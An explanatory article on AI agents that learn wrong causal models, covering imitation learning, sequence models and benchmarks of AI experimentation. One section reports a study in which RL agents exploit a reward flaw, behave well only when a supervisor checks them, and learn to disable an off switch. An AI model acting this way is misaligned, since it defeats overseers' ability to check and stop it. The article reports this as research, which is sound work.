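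Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent always reaches a steady state if nothing in the world is random and the true model is among the agent's current or fallback beliefs. This is because each change of belief eliminates at least one model, and there are only finitely many. The proof doesn't guarantee that the steady state is a good one. The tribe, for example, starts in a bad steady state and stays there.

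When outcomes are random, an agent can keep a false belief about an action even while taking that action. Suppose the dial is a gauge, but the agent gives the lever model a probability of 1 and forces the dial up every time. It gets the right pressure half the time instead of the expected 80%. A lever sometimes fails too, so no single result rules out the lever model, and the agent never lowers the probability it gives that model. This is a steady state by the definition above, although anyone else who counted the results would see that something was wrong. An agent that started with a probability of 0.9 would stop using the dial after about nine pushes on average.

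Even an agent with reasonable doubts can settle on the wrong action. Suppose the dial is a lever, the agent gives that model a probability of 0.7, and it considers only the immediate payoff. It pushes the dial, because pushing looks better than opening the valve whenever the probability is above 2/3. If either of the first two pushes fails, the probability drops below 2/3 and the agent goes back to the valve for good. This happens to 36% of such agents. A more patient agent would push for longer, but a long enough run of failures would stop it too.

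### Switching between two actions for ever

With randomness, an agent may never reach a steady state. In another example from the paper, an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. It considers only the first two of these three models possible, but the third is true.

| Model | Chance that right succeeds | Chance that left succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Right is better | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Left is better | 0.5 | 0.75 |
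| No difference (true) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

While the agent chooses right, each success multiplies the odds that right is better by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. One success and one failure together multiply the odds by 0.75. Right actually succeeds half the time, so the odds tend to fall until left looks better. The agent then chooses left, which also succeeds half the time, and the odds rise again, so the agent switches infinitely often. It never uses its fallback beliefs, because success and failure are both possible under all three models.

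The switching doesn't lower the agent's success rate here, but the false belief can. The agent always expects its preferred action to succeed at least 62.5% of the time, so it would turn down a third option that succeeded 60% of the time, even though its actual long-run success rate is 50%. That rate is strong evidence against both of its models, but updating by Bayes' rule only shifts probability from one to the other.

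Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete but doesn't know what is missing. It assigns each action a probability of producing a surprise, and assigns a value to what it would learn from one. This makes it more willing to experiment, but mainly when its familiar options are poor. For example, suppose the tribe discounts each day by a factor of 0.9. Performing the ritual forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Skipping it once is worth 81 if the sun stays down that day, and 100 if the tribe learns that it never needed the ritual. Even if the tribe valued a surprise at 100, it would skip the ritual only if it thought a surprise was at least 47% likely.

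### Causal confusion in imitation learning

An agent can also pick up a wrong causal model before it has acted. In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could observe, and then takes the actions it predicts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) pointed out that such a network can mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause.

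"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video of the windscreen and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and then drives badly. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

The light is tempting because it can predict the driver's braking accurately. Suppose the driver brakes for ten consecutive frames in every hundred, and the light follows the pedal one frame later. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 98% of the time. But a car that follows this rule never starts to brake, so the light never comes on, and nothing the car observes on the road contradicts the rule until the car hits something.

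De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by other researchers in which a network given the car's recent positions predicted the recorded driving better than one without them. But it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. In their own tests, on two control problems and three Atari games, they added the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, this improved the network's predictions of the expert's actions but lowered its score.

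Their remedy has two stages.

1. Train one network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs. In each training step, hide a random subset and tell the network which inputs it can see. With n inputs, this gives 2ⁿ policies, one for each hypothesis about which inputs cause the expert's actions.
2. Intervene to find the right subset. Either run some of the policies and compare their total rewards, or find situations where the policies disagree and ask the expert what to do.

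Comparing rewards closed most of the gap on the two control problems within tens of trial runs and picked out the true causes. A rival method needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on one of the control problems. Asking the expert helped on the control problems but not in the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that each represent one meaningful thing. Mixing the inputs of one control problem together made its results worse.

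De Haan and colleagues tested the remedy only in artificial settings, and researchers are still working on the problem. *GABRIL* (2025), for instance, uses records of where people look to guide a network to focus on the relevant parts of an image.

### Sequence models that take their own actions as evidence

Hiding the dashboard helps an imitator that sees too much. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that arises when the imitator sees less than the expert did. This error affects sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as language models do.

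In a simple example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns to predict the prize in whichever box is opened. The model then has to choose a box itself, without information about where the prize is. It picks one at random and predicts the prize with certainty, because it treats its own choice as if an informed expert had made it. If a is the choice of box, P(prize | a) = 1 in the expert's records, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2.

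Experience can reinforce a wrong causal model. Ortega and colleagues simulate a machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them. Each time it pulls an arm, it multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm doesn't pay out, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3, so a pull that wins nothing still doubles them. In one simulated run, the imitator pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although only five of the 20 rounds paid out.

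The correction is to treat past actions as interventions, so the model drops the factor of 6 and learns only from the payouts. In all three corrected runs that Ortega and colleagues show, the imitator ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

The correction depends on the causal graph. If opening a box put the prize inside it, the expert's records would look the same. The model would then be right to predict that it would find the prize in whichever box it chose, just as someone who pushes the dial should expect the pressure to change only if the dial controls it.

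Ortega and colleagues propose building the correction into a network by letting it act during training while an expert watches. After each of the network's actions, the expert reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the network for having given the expert's action a low probability. The sequence then continues from the network's own action. The network chose this action without access to what the expert knows, so it learns not to treat the action as evidence of that knowledge.

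Recordings alone aren't enough for this, because when the network's action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A trainer could continue with another recording in which the expert took the network's action, but in that recording the prize might be in the other box. More recordings don't solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues left open.

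This matters less in practice the sooner observations reveal what the expert knew. If the model can see the prize through the lid, its own choice adds no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many domains for this reason. They also note that standard reinforcement learning avoids it, because the model doesn't predict the agent's actions.

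### Learning when something overrides the agent's actions

Reinforcement learning has a related problem when the action carried out isn't the one the agent chose. A supervisor may block a dangerous move, or a damaged motor may respond wrongly. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that common learning algorithms trained in the same environment then behave as if different causal diagrams were true.

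In one test, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

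| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning does far worse and never improves, because it assigns each reward to the action that took place. When the supervisor replaces "exploit" with "abort", Q-learning counts the loss of 3 against "abort", and "exploit" keeps the high value it earned when it went through. Q-learning in effect optimises a causal diagram in which the agent's choices are always carried out.

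The two versions of Sarsa differ in how they estimate the value of the next step. Virtual Sarsa uses the action its policy would choose, so it ignores the supervisor, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually takes place. It learns that acting in reality tends to end in an abort, so it avoids reality, but it doesn't learn that its own exploiting causes the abort. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so they take every effect of the supervisor into account. The resulting agent behaves well when the supervisor checks it and exploits the flaw when exploiting it counts.

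Ignoring the supervisor can be useful for safety. In a second environment, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. But in a third, where drinking whisky makes an agent's later moves erratic, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it and the other two avoided it. Both environments override the agent's actions, and each algorithm either accounts for the overrides in both or ignores them in both. To get the right behaviour in both, designers must decide which overrides the algorithm should treat as part of the world. These environments are all very small, so the results establish what the algorithms optimize for rather than how large systems behave.

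### How well current AI agents experiment

An agent that experiments well can correct many of these wrong models. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced WorldTest, in which people and AI models explore a small grid world without any reward and then answer questions about how it works. Across 43 such worlds, 517 people outperformed five models from 2025 at predicting hidden parts of the grid, noticing changed rules and planning. The comparison favoured people somewhat, because their score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt.

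The models also explored differently from people, who restarted every world at least once and often repeated similar actions afterwards, as someone would to test a hypothesis. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of the 43 worlds. Some models detected that new observations contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still relied on those rules.

Newer models have overtaken people on a similar test, but not on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026 (Chollet, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models and lists "True Local Effect, False World Model" among their common failures.

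ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%. At one setting, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. These scores come from a setup that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. When it could carry forward only its own notes, its best score was 62.7%. The games are deterministic, so a single surprising result can refute a wrong rule.

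In "blicket" tasks, which test experimentation with fewer distractions, a learner places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. The rule may be that any one of the special objects is enough, or that all of them must be present. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models reliably found "any" rules but failed on "all" rules, a bias that human adults share.

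A rule that requires all the special objects together takes more work to find than a rule that requires any one of them. Suppose two of four objects are special. If either is enough to produce the effect, testing each object alone reveals both. If both are needed, all four tests fail, and a learner who doesn't know how many objects are special still has eleven possible combinations of two or more to consider.

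In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults and six language models chose their own tests in a task of this kind. The table shows how often they found both the rule and the objects.

| | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5, a 2025 model, therefore did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that it did worse than the top people on "all" rules, but they define the top people as those who got everything right.

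Under the "all" rule, 69% of people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12% of them succeeded. Evidently, planning good tests doesn't help learners who then see the results of different ones.

Systems with noise and many variables are harder. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a limited budget to find the direct causes of an outcome. If X affects Z and Z affects the outcome, forcing X changes the outcome even though X isn't a direct cause. An agent can rule X out by holding Z fixed while it varies X, but many models never did this. When the effects were linear, 94.4% of the traceable errors arose before the agent had made any comparison that could settle the question.

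Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when given data from controlled experiments, and in 9 when the experiments left the other variables free to vary. In another test, a budget 125 times larger raised an agent's success rate from 17% to 78%, but most of its remaining errors came from uncontrolled experiments. Three other models ran controlled experiments after receiving written instructions, and then succeeded in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra ran them without being told to and succeeded in every case.

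None of those systems had a hidden cause. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on simulated production systems that do have one. Something has reduced the system's output, and the agent can run 15 experiments, choosing from about 25 controls, to find the cause and recommend a repair. GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the fault correctly in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The models were compared with scripted procedures rather than with people, so it is unclear how well a person would do.

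The share of systems repaired, whether or not the explanation was right, depended heavily on the kind of fault.

| What makes the system misleading | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control changes the reported output but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| The records suggest moving a control the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
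| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The systems in the first row resemble a control room where the dial is only a gauge, and even the best model failed to repair about a fifth of them. When there are two independent causes, repairing one improves the output, and an agent that stops there never finds the other. Agents that tried a working repair almost always recommended it, so most of the failures involved repairs they had never tried.
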